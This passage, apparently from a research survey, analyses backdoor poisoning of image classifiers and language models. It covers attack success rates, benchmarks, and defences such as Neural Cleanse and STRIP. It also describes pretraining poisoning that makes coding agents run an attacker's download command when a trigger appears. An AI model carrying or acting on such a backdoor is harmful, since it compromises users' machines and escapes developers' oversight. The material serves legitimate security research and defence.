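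The paper gives no figures for the trigger's effect on a clean model, but the results across targets also help to show how much of the attack's success comes from the poison. The trigger pattern is the same whichever class the attacker chooses, and a clean model gives each triggered image only one label, so the attack's success rate on a clean model, averaged over all ten CIFAR-10 targets, can't exceed about 11%. The poisoned models averaged 93%, so at least 80 percentage points come from the poison.

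ImageNet was much harder. The 520 images are only 0.4% of the training set but about 40% of the target class. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues poisoned 600 images at 10/255. The success rate was 0.08% when they chose the images at random and 57% when they chose the smoothest images of the target class. This suggests that the texture of a detailed photograph makes the pattern harder for both the network and people to detect.

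Doubling the trigger's strength at test time from 10/255 to 20/255 raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 95.72% to 99.99%. At 20/255, poisoning a single training image was enough for a 99.15% success rate.

The attack worked about as well on other convolutional networks, succeeding 89% to 99% of the time with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Yang and colleagues also tested two transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They gave the attacker 100 poisoned images (0.2% of the training set) because transformers usually need more data. The attack succeeded 76% of the time on one transformer and 54% on the other. Doubling the trigger's strength raised both rates to at least 94%.

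They also re-tested earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, first with 20 images at 10/255 and then with 500 images (1%) under each attack's own published settings:

| Attack | 20 images, 10/255 | 500 images, published settings |
|---|---|---|
| Sinusoid | 0.4% | 92.5% |
| Label-consistent attack | 0.6% | 23.1% |
| Sleeper Agent (one source class) | 0.7% | 61.3% |
| Narcissus, without amplification in the first column | 0.5% | 50.1% |
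| Attack by Yu and colleagues | 10.2% | 93.1% |
| Checkerboard (16/255 in the second column) | 95.7% | 100% |

Checkerboard's advantage is therefore largest when the attacker can poison very few images. With 500 poisoned images, the 2019 sinusoid did nearly as well as the attack by Yu and colleagues, which requires far more computation. Checkerboard took less than a tenth of a second to make the CIFAR-10 poison, while some optimised attacks needed more than a day on ImageNet.

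### What the derivation proves

The proof shows that the chessboard maximises a score for how easily a linear classifier can separate a large set of triggered images from clean ones. The victim has a different task, sorting images into ten classes when 20 of the images have a faint pattern and a correct label. The formula includes neither the labels nor the number of poisoned images.

The optimal pattern also depends on which pixels count as neighbours. Diagonal neighbours in a chessboard have the same value, so its score drops if the model also includes similarity between diagonal neighbours. Yang and colleagues calculate that stripes one pixel wide score higher than the chessboard when a diagonal pair has more than about half the weight of an adjacent pair.

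Their comparison of patterns, with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images at 10/255, shows how far the score predicts success:

| Pattern | Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 7,936 | 95.7% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 3,968 | 84.0% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 3,968 | 58.4% |
| Each pixel +1 or −1 at random | about 3,968 | 4.2% |

The pattern with the highest score was the most successful. But the other three all have the same score as each other, and their success rates differ by up to 80 percentage points. Regularity seems to matter a great deal. A small filter can detect stripes or a chessboard anywhere in the image, while a random pattern looks different at every position.

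A larger gap between the theory and the experiments is that the linear theory doesn't explain why the attack works despite data augmentation. Mirroring a 32-pixel-wide image, or shifting it by one pixel, swaps the light and dark squares of the checkerboard. If a network sees both versions equally often, the average change to the poisoned images is zero, so the trigger adds no linear separability. Yang and colleagues trained their networks with standard augmentation, and the attack still worked, presumably because a deep network can detect the alternating pattern in either version.

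The score can also mislead about strength, because it grows with α² and so implies that a stronger training trigger is always better. Flynn and colleagues prove that, for linear models with mislabelled poison and a fixed test-time trigger, attack success peaks at some training strength and then declines. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned images so easy to classify that they have little influence on the weights. Yang and colleagues found that stronger training triggers generally helped, but they tested only small strengths.

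### Defences and their cost

Yang and colleagues tested about 20 existing defences. Those that change the training or repair the finished model had almost no effect on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | What it does | Clean accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.6% | 95.7% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | isolates images whose loss falls early and unlearns them | 91.4% | 97.6% |
| ESTI | separates images by loss and moves suspects to an extra class | 94.6% | 97.2% |
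| FT-SAM | fine-tunes the model on clean images and penalises large weights | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| ANP | removes neurons that react strongly to small weight changes | 94.2% | 95.5% |
| D3 | pushes the weights away from their trained values | 93.9% | 95.6% |

Filters for the training set did no better. Spectral signatures flagged 15% of the clean images and none of the poisoned ones. ASSET, which is designed to raise the loss on poisoned images, caught a quarter of them but flagged 39% of the clean images. A filter would have to catch almost every poisoned image to stop this attack, since one can be enough when the attacker doubles the trigger's strength. Neural Cleanse also failed to flag the model.

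Blurring and compression were far more effective. A chessboard alternates at every pixel, so any process that smooths out fine detail should weaken it. Yang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could get around this by making the squares two pixels wide and poisoning 100 images (0.2%) instead of 20:

| Processing | Clean accuracy | One-pixel squares | Two-pixel squares | Two-pixel squares, double strength at test time |
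|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak blur (σ = 0.5) | 94.3% | 96.0% | 43.5% | 90.9% |
| Stronger blur (σ = 1) | 93.1% | 0.7% | 70.8% | 99.8% |
| Average over 5 by 5 pixels | 88.4% | 1.2% | 15.3% | 72.6% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 92.4% | 0.6% | 47.5% | 98.4% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 89.7% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 52.7% |
| Removing the finest wave patterns | 94.9% | 0.6% | 47.9% | 92.6% |

Yang and colleagues note that strong processing often lowers accuracy, as the 5 by 5 average and heavy JPEG compression do. But the method in the bottom row stopped the original attack without lowering accuracy. On the ImageNet subset, JPEG at quality 85 cut the original attack's success rate to 0.2% and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

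Yang and colleagues conclude that such processing does not fundamentally defeat the attack, because the coarser pattern survives it. But the coarser pattern needs five times as many images and usually a stronger trigger at test time. It is also the worse choice if the owner barely processes the images, as the top row shows. The attacker has to choose a pattern before the owner trains the model, and may not know how the owner will process the images.

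An owner who knows the exact pattern can also measure how much of it each image contains and subtract that amount. This left clean accuracy at 94.7% and cut the attack's success rate to 50%, but the rate returned to 89% when the attacker doubled the trigger's strength. The subtraction may be incomplete because very dark and very bright pixels can't change by the full amount in both directions, which makes the trigger uneven across the image. Removing the average then leaves traces that grow with the trigger's strength.

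Yang and colleagues did not test purification with a generative model, such as PureGen or PureVQ-GAN. On CIFAR-10, those methods removed Narcissus triggers about as well as JPEG did, so they would probably remove one-pixel squares too. It is unclear whether they would remove the two-pixel squares, which partly survived JPEG.

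## What happens when the attacks are tested under the same conditions

When Yang and colleagues re-tested earlier attacks alongside Checkerboard, several scored far below their published success rates. Schwarzschild and colleagues had found the same in 2021, when they tested six clean-label attacks, two with triggers and four without, under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, the label-consistent attack succeeded in 1.00% of trials and the 2019 hidden-trigger attack in 2.67%. When the team reproduced the original experiments, these attacks succeeded in 86% and 69% of trials.

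### The benchmark

The original papers used different networks, budgets and classes, and some ran few trials; the hidden-trigger paper reported only ten on CIFAR-10. In the benchmark, a seeded random draw picks the classes, the test image and the base images for each of 100 trials, so all the attacks run on the same selections. The attacker can alter 500 training images (1%) by up to 8/255, add any 5 by 5 patch to the test image, and use a trained ResNet-18 as a surrogate. The victim trains a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 or a VGG11 from scratch with the usual flips and crops, and the score is the average over the three.

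In a separate fine-tuning test, the victim takes a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes, and retrains only its last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, of which 25 (1%) are poisoned.

| Attack | From scratch, CIFAR-10 | From scratch, Tiny-ImageNet | Last layer only, known network | Last layer only, unknown network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 1.00% | 0% | 5% | 6.5% |
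| Hidden trigger | 2.67% | 0% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Feature collision (no trigger) | 1.33% | 4% | 22% | 7% |
| Convex polytope (no trigger) | 0.67% | 0% | 33% | 7% |
| Bullseye polytope (no trigger) | 2.33% | 44% | 85% | 8.5% |
| Witches' Brew (no trigger) | 26% | 32% | – | – |

The CIFAR-10 scores of the two backdoor attacks are too low to show that any backdoor exists. A clean ResNet-18 with 95% accuracy gives an image any particular wrong label about 0.6% of the time, and a patch could raise that a little. The paper also has small inconsistencies that don't change the conclusion. The hidden-trigger attack's results on the three networks are 0%, 4% and 1%, which average 1.67%, not the reported 2.67%. An appendix gives the two attacks 3% and 2% in the known-network fine-tuning test, instead of 5% and 10%.

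### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues started from their reproductions and changed one condition at a time to find out why the original results were so much better.

The label-consistent reproduction used 500 poisoned images with an infinity-norm budget of 16/255 and a 3 by 3 patch in one corner, and the victim trained a narrow network from scratch. The hidden-trigger reproduction used 800 poisoned images (1.6%) and an 8 by 8 patch, and the victim retrained only the last layer of a variant of AlexNet. Neither reproduction used flips or crops.

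| Change | Label-consistent | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 69% |
| Victim uses ResNet-18 | 80% | 18% |
| Victim rescales pixel values and uses flips and crops | 1% | 11% |
| Budget of 8/255 | 10% | 59% |
| 5 by 5 patch | 97% | 33% |
| Attacker doesn't know the victim's network | 86% (already the case) | 2% |
| Victim fine-tunes a network trained on other data | 2% | 25% |

The hidden-trigger attack's success rate fell by 51 percentage points when the victim used ResNet-18 instead of the original AlexNet variant. The AlexNet variant was an easy target, and few owners would deploy it because it classified only 77% of clean test images correctly. The label-consistent attack hardly depended on the architecture.

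In the benchmark, the label-consistent attack succeeded only 1% of the time once the victim rescaled the pixel values and augmented the data with flips and crops. The flips and crops are probably the main cause, because Turner and colleagues had seen them defeat a single patch in 2018. They responded by putting a patch in all four corners, but the benchmark tests the version with one patch. The result is therefore a fair score for the one-patch version but weak evidence about the four-patch version, which was designed for augmentation.

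Halving the budget lowered the label-consistent attack's success rate by 76 points. For the hidden-trigger attack, the paper gives the original budget as 16/255 in one place and 8/255 in another. If 8/255 is right, the 69% and 59% results come from two runs of the same experiment, and the difference between them is chance. Either way, the budget matters little when the attacker knows the frozen network, as Saha and colleagues had also found.

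The benchmark's 5 by 5 patch helps the label-consistent attack but hurts the hidden-trigger attack, which succeeded 20% of the time with a 3 by 3 patch, 33% with 5 by 5 and 69% with 8 by 8. The patch's pattern can matter as much as its size. When Schwarzschild and colleagues gave the label-consistent attack the hidden-trigger attack's patch, shrunk to 3 by 3 pixels, its success rate fell from 86% to 2%.

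Poison made for AlexNet succeeded only 2% of the time on ResNet-18. The 18% success rate in the architecture test was presumably for poison made on ResNet-18 itself. If so, an attacker who doesn't know the victim's network loses most of the little success that remained.

In the hidden-trigger reproduction, the victim fine-tuned the network on the same CIFAR-10 images it was first trained on. Real owners usually fine-tune on new data, so Schwarzschild and colleagues switched to a network trained on CIFAR-100, and success fell from 69% to 25%. The overlap may explain little of this drop, because the new network was a ResNet-18, and switching to ResNet-18 alone had reduced success to 18%. The label-consistent attack's 2% success in this test is also weak evidence, because Turner and colleagues designed that attack for training from scratch.

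The hidden-trigger attack relies on fixed features, so its 2.67% success rate against models trained from scratch is not surprising. Its success rate of 10% or less under fine-tuning is a more serious weakness, because Saha and colleagues designed the attack for fine-tuning.

### How far Sleeper Agent answers the criticism

Souri and colleagues compared Sleeper Agent with the same two attacks, using random class pairs, 500 poisoned images and victims trained from scratch:

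| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger | 3.5% | 3.8% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| Label-consistent | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| Sleeper Agent | 78.8% | 76.0% | 86.6% | 80.5% |

Sleeper Agent therefore shows that a clean-label backdoor can survive ordinary training with flips and crops. The attack might not reach 80% on the 2021 benchmark, however, because the comparison was easier in several ways.

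Souri and colleagues tested Sleeper Agent with a budget of 16/255, twice the benchmark's. At 8/255, its success rate on ResNet-18 was 37%, but that test used an 8 by 8 patch, which covers more than twice as many pixels as the benchmark's 5 by 5 patch. The smallest patch they report for CIFAR-10 is 6 by 6, which reached 65% with a budget of 20/255. They report no run with both the benchmark's budget and its patch size, but the success rate would probably be below 37%.

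The attacker in the benchmark also has only a ResNet-18. When Sleeper Agent's poison was made with a single ResNet-18, it succeeded only about 30% of the time on the other two networks, so the attacker behind the 76% and 87% in the table probably had surrogates closer to the victims' networks.

Witches' Brew, the triggerless attack whose gradient matching Sleeper Agent adapts, was tested on the actual benchmark. It succeeded in 45% of trials on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. Sleeper Agent's task is harder because it must affect photographs the attacker has never seen, so these scores are a more cautious guide to how well it could do on the benchmark.

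### Augmentation as a defence

If flips and crops can defeat an attack by accident, stronger augmentation might work as a defense. Borgnia and colleagues tested this with mixup, which blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to the rectangle's area.

They put a plain 4 by 4 patch on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images of the target class, poisoning either a tenth of the class or all of it. The results are averages over four runs:

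| Training | Success, 500 images (1%) | Clean accuracy | Success, 5,000 images (10%) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57% | 94% | 100% | 85% |
| Mixup | 42% | 95% | 100% | 85% |
| CutMix | 23% | 95% | 36% | 94% |

Mixup leaves the whole patch in the picture, only fainter, and still paired with part of the target label. CutMix often cuts the patch up or covers it. When the whole class was poisoned, CutMix also raised clean accuracy by nine points. A network trained on that data can learn to recognise the class by the patch alone and then fail on clean images of the class. CutMix counters this by making the network learn the class's real features. With 500 poisoned images, clean accuracy had fallen little, so there was little to recover.

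The order changes for faint, optimised poison that covers the whole image. Borgnia and colleagues tested Witches' Brew with 500 poisoned images at 16/255, against a victim who had added one of these methods. They also tested an adaptive attacker, who trains the surrogate with the same method:

| Training | Ordinary attacker | Adaptive attacker | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
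| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Mixup of two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp (trains on the hardest of several altered copies) | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

The paper's title claims protection "without an accuracy tradeoff". This is roughly true of CutMix and two-image mixup, but the two methods that nearly stopped the ordinary attack lowered accuracy by about five and six points. An adaptive attacker also regained much of the success that mixup had taken away. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the 15-point difference between the two CutMix results could be due to chance.

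Sleeper Agent held up better than Witches' Brew, with its success rate falling only from 85% to 70% against mixup. Augmentation takes little compute and is worth using, but a model's owner can't rely on it against an attacker who has prepared for it.

### Newer benchmarks

BackdoorBench is much larger than the 2021 benchmark. Wu and colleagues ran 20 attacks against 32 defences at five poisoning rates, on four networks and four datasets, which gave 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence. That is less than a quarter of all possible combinations, but still far more than any paper introducing a new attack could test.

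The benchmark includes only attacks that are easy to implement and reproduce, and leaves out those with many steps, many settings or results that vary from run to run. This makes the comparisons more reliable, but it limits what they can show about faint, correctly labelled poison, because it can exclude the optimised attacks that most need independent testing. Neither Sleeper Agent nor Narcissus is among the 20 attacks tested.

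Tests of defences have a similar gap. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 defence papers published since 2018, found that most evaluations used older attacks with changed labels and few used clean-label attacks. Only about a fifth of the papers used the full ImageNet dataset. The review therefore re-ran 15 defences against five attacks, including Narcissus.

The 2021 benchmark is also out of date because it requires a 5 by 5 patch, which rules out full-image triggers such as those of Narcissus and Checkerboard. Its low scores therefore don't measure what the newer attacks can do. Checkerboard has exceeded 95% attack success on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images at 10/255.

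### Why a percentage is a poor measure of effort

Attacks with the same poisoning rate are not necessarily comparable. These are the success rates when Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000, with each attack in its original setting:

| Poisoned images | Training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Label-consistent | Hidden trigger |
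|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 300 | 30,000 | 72% | 55% | 30% | 59% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

With the same 1% of training images poisoned, the label-consistent attack looks ineffective on a training set of 20,000 images but highly effective on one of 50,000. Over the same increase, convex polytope's success rate falls from 100% to 26%. A paper that tested both attacks on small datasets would rank them in the opposite order from one that used all of CIFAR-10.

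A percentage also doesn't show how hard it is to place the poison. Schwarzschild and colleagues checked the sources of the first 100 Google Images results for each CIFAR-10 class and found that the largest source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class. Someone who controls a single website may therefore not get many images into a scraped dataset. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, a tenth of one class is only 0.01% of the whole, but in ImageNet that is more than 100 images.

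These experiments can't show whether the number of poisoned images is a better measure, because the poisoned and clean images increase together. Separating their effects requires adding clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed, which researchers have done on a large scale with language models.

### Language models: 250 documents

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from a very large collection of text. The developer then uses post-training to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can publish poisoned documents on the web and hope that the developer collects them. The trigger is a word or string of characters, so there is no pixel budget, and the attacker can write the whole document.

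*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) still measured the attacker's effort as a percentage of the pre-training data. Poisoning 0.1% was enough for several kinds of attack, most of which survived post-training, and 0.001% was enough for the simplest. Anthropic, an AI developer, objects that such percentages are unrealistic for large models, because training data grows with model size and a fixed percentage soon becomes an enormous amount of text.

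Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, therefore fixed the number of poisoned documents. They pre-trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the standard ratio, and the others got half or twice as much. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. These were intended to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

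They measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. An increase of 50 meant a clear loss of quality. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones trained at the standard ratio, but this did not weaken the backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

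The pattern also held in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another, a model was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect.

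The figure of 250 documents applies to a very simple behaviour, measured straight after pre-training. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and Souly and colleagues found that their pre-training attacks did not persist through post-training. They left open whether more complex behaviours would need more documents.

### Language models: 92.7% in 32 attempts

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor in models trained as agents that type commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training text, then put the models through three stages of clean post-training.

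The two triggers tested were a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, and any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an ordinary request from a user at that company. The most effective poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that the command is the correct response to the trigger. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent were much less effective.

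The headline result is a 92.7% success rate for the largest model with the file-path trigger. To get this figure, Hu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each request and counted a success if at least one contained the command. The rate for single answers is much lower:

| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | At least one of 32 answers | Single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
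| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues argue that an agent will encounter the trigger many times and that the attacker needs only one success. That is a good reason to report the first figure, since one malicious command can compromise a computer. But success rates for image classifiers count each triggered image once, so 50.9% is the closer comparison. Models trained without poison never issued the command, so the backdoor accounts for all of the successes.

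The two columns also show that the attack succeeds mainly on certain requests. If every request with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of producing the command in each answer, about 44% of requests would produce it at least once in 32 tries. The actual figure was 10.5%, so most requests almost never set off the backdoor.

At 0.1%, the poison came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the 2025 study. When Hu and colleagues used only 250 documents, the final success rate was 0% in every model they tested, even with 32 attempts. With 2,500 documents, it was at most 1.4%. So the 2025 result doesn't mean that 250 documents can plant any behaviour in any model.

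A fixed number of documents may not be enough for this behaviour either. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the 32-attempt success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, each trained on an amount of text suited to its size. Each figure comes from a single training run. Three runs of the largest model with 0.1% poison ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so chance may explain part of these differences.

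## How a triggered model behaves and what gives it away

A trigger works by changing the logits, the scores that the network's last layer gives to each class. An attack success rate counts only final labels, but methods for detecting or removing backdoors look for traces of the change in logits.

### One photograph, with and without the trigger

Suppose a backdoored network sorts pictures into trucks, deer and birds, and the attacker's target label is "deer". In a photograph of a truck without the trigger, wheels and straight edges produce strong features, and the last layer gives these features a large weight for "truck". The features that respond to the trigger stay near zero, so the backdoor barely affects the scores.

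When the attacker adds the trigger, the network still detects the wheels, but the trigger's features now become active too, and training has given them a large weight for "deer". In this invented example, the full trigger adds 8 to the deer score and takes 1 off the truck score:

| Input | Truck score | Deer score | Bird score | Probability of "deer" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7% | truck |
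| Trigger half covered | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 37.6% | truck |
| 60% of the trigger visible | 5.4 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 59.7% | deer |
| Full trigger | 5.0 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 98.2% | deer |

The probability of a class is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. The label flips once the deer score passes the truck score, which happens here when about 56% of the trigger is visible. (The example assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the visible part, which is only roughly true of real networks.)

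The half-covered trigger counts as a failure even though it makes "deer" over 50 times as probable. The same trigger can also work on one truck and fail on another. If the first truck had scored only 4 for "truck", a third of the trigger would have been enough.

*LoRA as Oracle* made Narcissus triggers for new datasets and found that they were weak at a budget of 16/255, with a success rate of only 23%. A strong backdoor required a budget of 32/255.

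A backdoored network can label a triggered truck as a deer even if the truck's internal features don't resemble a deer's. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) measured how similar images are in the features that a network normally uses to recognise the target class. In a late layer of networks with a BadNets backdoor, clean images of the target class had an average similarity of 0.56 to one another. Clean images of other classes had a similarity of 0.39 to the target class, and triggered images from those other classes had 0.32. The trigger therefore raised the target score through other features. Six of the eight attacks they measured showed this pattern. In the other two, which alter each image differently, the trigger raised the similarity from about 0.25 to about 0.6.

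Poisoning can also affect a model's scores when the trigger is absent. *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in models that describe images in words, changed-label poisoning makes the target word more likely even for clean images, and used this to identify backdoored models with over 90% accuracy.

### Spare capacity

A backdoor works only if the network can learn the trigger and still classify clean images correctly. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when this is possible. They define a patch as any change to an image, visible or not, that leaves its true label the same, such as a sticker on a stop sign.

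Suppose each image consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is 0 in every clean image. The true label is "positive" when x₁ is above 0. A linear classifier answers "positive" when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0

The model classifies clean images correctly as long as w₁ is positive, whatever the value of w₂. The attacker's patch sets x₂ to 1. If x₁ always lies between −1 and 1, a model with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 classifies every clean image correctly and every patched image as "positive".

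Manoj and Blum call this kind of room memorization capacity, the largest number of separate sets of abnormal inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still labelling normal inputs correctly. In the example it is 1. For a linear classifier with d input features, whose clean data vary in only s directions, it is at least d − s.

Their main result is that a backdoor attack of the kind they study is possible if this capacity, counted over sets of patched images, is at least 1, and impossible if it is 0. A capacity of k allows k different triggers at once. If a linear classifier has far more input dimensions than its data occupy, a random pattern works with high probability, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the data. Photographs vary in every direction, but very little in some, and Checkerboard exploits those directions.

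The number of poisoned examples the theorem requires doesn't depend on the number of clean examples. Souly and colleagues found much the same in language models four years later.

The theory covers only two-class problems with mislabelled poison and a learner that picks a model with the fewest training errors. It therefore doesn't apply to the label-consistent attack, Sleeper Agent, Narcissus or Checkerboard, and it doesn't show how much spare capacity a particular deep network has.

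Stricter training requirements may also expose the poison. Manoj and Blum prove this for linear classifiers that must keep a wide margin between the decision boundary and every training image. If the patch is shorter than the margin and there are enough poisoned examples, no such classifier fits the whole training set, and the remaining errors are a sign that something is wrong. Similarly, when they trained networks on handwritten digits to resist small changes to the images, the training loss rose with the share of poison. The general version of the theorem assumes that the owner knows which patches the attacker might use.

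### Predictions that stay fixed

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, check each input while the model is in use. They lay other pictures over it and see how much the predictions vary. In a simplified version, the owner lays ten pictures over the clean truck and gets "truck" four times, "deer" three times and "bird" three times. The entropy, a measure of this spread, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of predictions for each class. Here it is about 1.57 bits. If the truck has the trigger and all ten predictions are "deer", the entropy is 0. The owner rejects any input whose entropy falls below a chosen threshold.

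STRIP works only if the trigger still dominates the prediction after the overlay. *MISA* (2021) shows cases where the added picture changes the trigger so much that the network no longer responds to it. Inputs with triggers in the main part of the image sometimes produced higher entropy than clean inputs, whereas STRIP flags inputs with low entropy. For some models trained on traffic signs and on clothing, the entropies of clean and triggered inputs overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them.

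All-to-all attacks are a more basic problem. They relabel each marked image as the next class, so the attacker's label depends on what the picture shows, and an overlay can change it. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested two related methods that look for predictions that stay stable when an image's pixel values or the network's weights are amplified. With a single target label, both methods found every BadNets image in a CIFAR-10 training set. With all-to-all labels, they found 20% and 8% of the BadNets images.

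### A small change that works on every image

Neural Cleanse examines the finished model and needs only a few clean images. For each class t, it searches for a mask m and a pattern p that turn every image x into

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The search minimises

the sum of L(x′, t; θ) over the clean images + λ · (size of the mask)

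The first term makes the model give the label t, and the second keeps the changed area small. Changing enough of the picture can make the model give any label, but a class with a patch backdoor should need only a few changed pixels.

To decide whether a mask is unusually small, the owner compares it with the masks for the other classes. Suppose that ten classes need masks of 9, 60, 64, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 84 pixels. The median is 71, and the median distance from it is 7. The standard score for the smallest mask is

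0.6745 × (71 − 9) / 7 ≈ 6.0

The usual threshold is 2, so Neural Cleanse would flag this class. The next smallest mask scores only 1.1.

In tests by Yang, Miller and Kesidis, Neural Cleanse identified the target class in 90% of trials on CIFAR-10 networks with a BadNets backdoor, which used 50 poisoned images (0.1% of the training set). It also raised a false alarm in 28% of trials on clean networks. Against the label-consistent attack, which used 2,500 poisoned images (5%), it never identified the target class.

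Narcissus defeats the mask search. Its real trigger covers the whole image, but *LoRA as Oracle* found that the search still produced a small mask for every class. Changing about 30 to 50 of the 1,024 pixels was enough to send roughly 96% of images to any class. The true target's mask was the sixth smallest of ten in one network and the ninth smallest in another, so mask size did not reveal which class the attacker had chosen.

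### Poisoned images that stand apart

An owner who still has the training set can look for poisoned images directly. Spectral signatures, a defence from 2018, finds the directions in which the features of images with the same label vary most, then removes the images furthest out in those directions. It uses the fact that, as Manoj and Blum explain, a group of outliers increases the variance in the direction that separates it from the rest.

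How well this works depends on the number of poisoned images and their distance from the clean ones. Suppose the features of each group have a variance of 1 in every direction, the two groups' averages are a distance g apart, and a share α of the class is poisoned. The variance along the line between the groups is then

1 + α(1 − α)g²

| Poisoned images in a class of 5,000 | Distance g | Variance along the line |
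|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 | 4.24 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 6 | 1.14 |

The top row is easy to detect. The other two could easily go unnoticed in a real network, where natural variation differs greatly between directions. The middle row resembles the 2019 hidden-trigger attack, whose poisoned images mostly looked typical of their class. The bottom row may help explain why spectral signatures found none of the Checkerboard images.

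An attacker can also reduce the separation on purpose. Adaptive-Blend, a 2023 attack, adds some triggered images with their correct labels, so that the trigger alone no longer sets the poisoned images apart.

Activation clustering, a related defence, splits the images in each class into two groups by their activations in the network's last hidden layer and treats the smaller group as poisoned. In CIFAR-10 tests by Hou and colleagues, it found 99.5% of BadNets images but none of the poisoned images from the blended-pattern and label-consistent attacks. They poisoned 10% of the training images, or 5,000, which is the size of one class. If they used the same rate for the label-consistent attack, every image in the target class was poisoned, so there was no clean group for comparison.

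The poisoning rate is a weaker explanation for the failures on all-to-all attacks, because these attacks spread the poisoned images over all ten classes. Activation clustering found almost none of these images. When Hou and colleagues plotted the features of each layer, the poisoned images in the all-to-all version of BadNets were separate from the clean images in some early and middle layers but mixed with them again in later layers.

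FLARE therefore combines all the layers. It takes the most unusual value from each feature map, groups the images by these values and treats the more tightly packed group as poisoned. It found more than 95% of the poisoned images in 21 of 22 CIFAR-10 tests and 80.5% in the remaining one, while flagging at most 0.3% of clean images. These tests used 250 times as many poisoned images as the main Checkerboard experiment, so they don't show whether FLARE could find a very small number of poisoned images.

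### Are triggers easier to learn?

Many defences, such as anti-backdoor learning, assume that a network learns a trigger more easily than it learns real features. A patch looks the same in every poisoned image, while objects such as deer vary in pose, size and background.

Hou and colleagues tested the assumption by following networks through their first ten passes over the CIFAR-10 training data. With one target label, the attack success rate for BadNets rose quickly to nearly 100%. The rate stayed below clean accuracy in the all-to-all version, and even lower when the attacker gave each poisoned image a random label.

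Maps showed that in an ordinary BadNets attack, the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction were concentrated around the patch. In the all-to-all version, they covered more of the picture than they did for a clean image. This makes sense, because the network has to recognise what the picture shows as well as detect the patch.

The assumption held for the ordinary attacks in this experiment, which use a single target label and changed labels. It is less safe for clean-label attacks such as Narcissus and Checkerboard, which anti-backdoor learning had failed against.

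### Why some assumption is unavoidable

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that every defence needs assumptions, because without them a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural feature.

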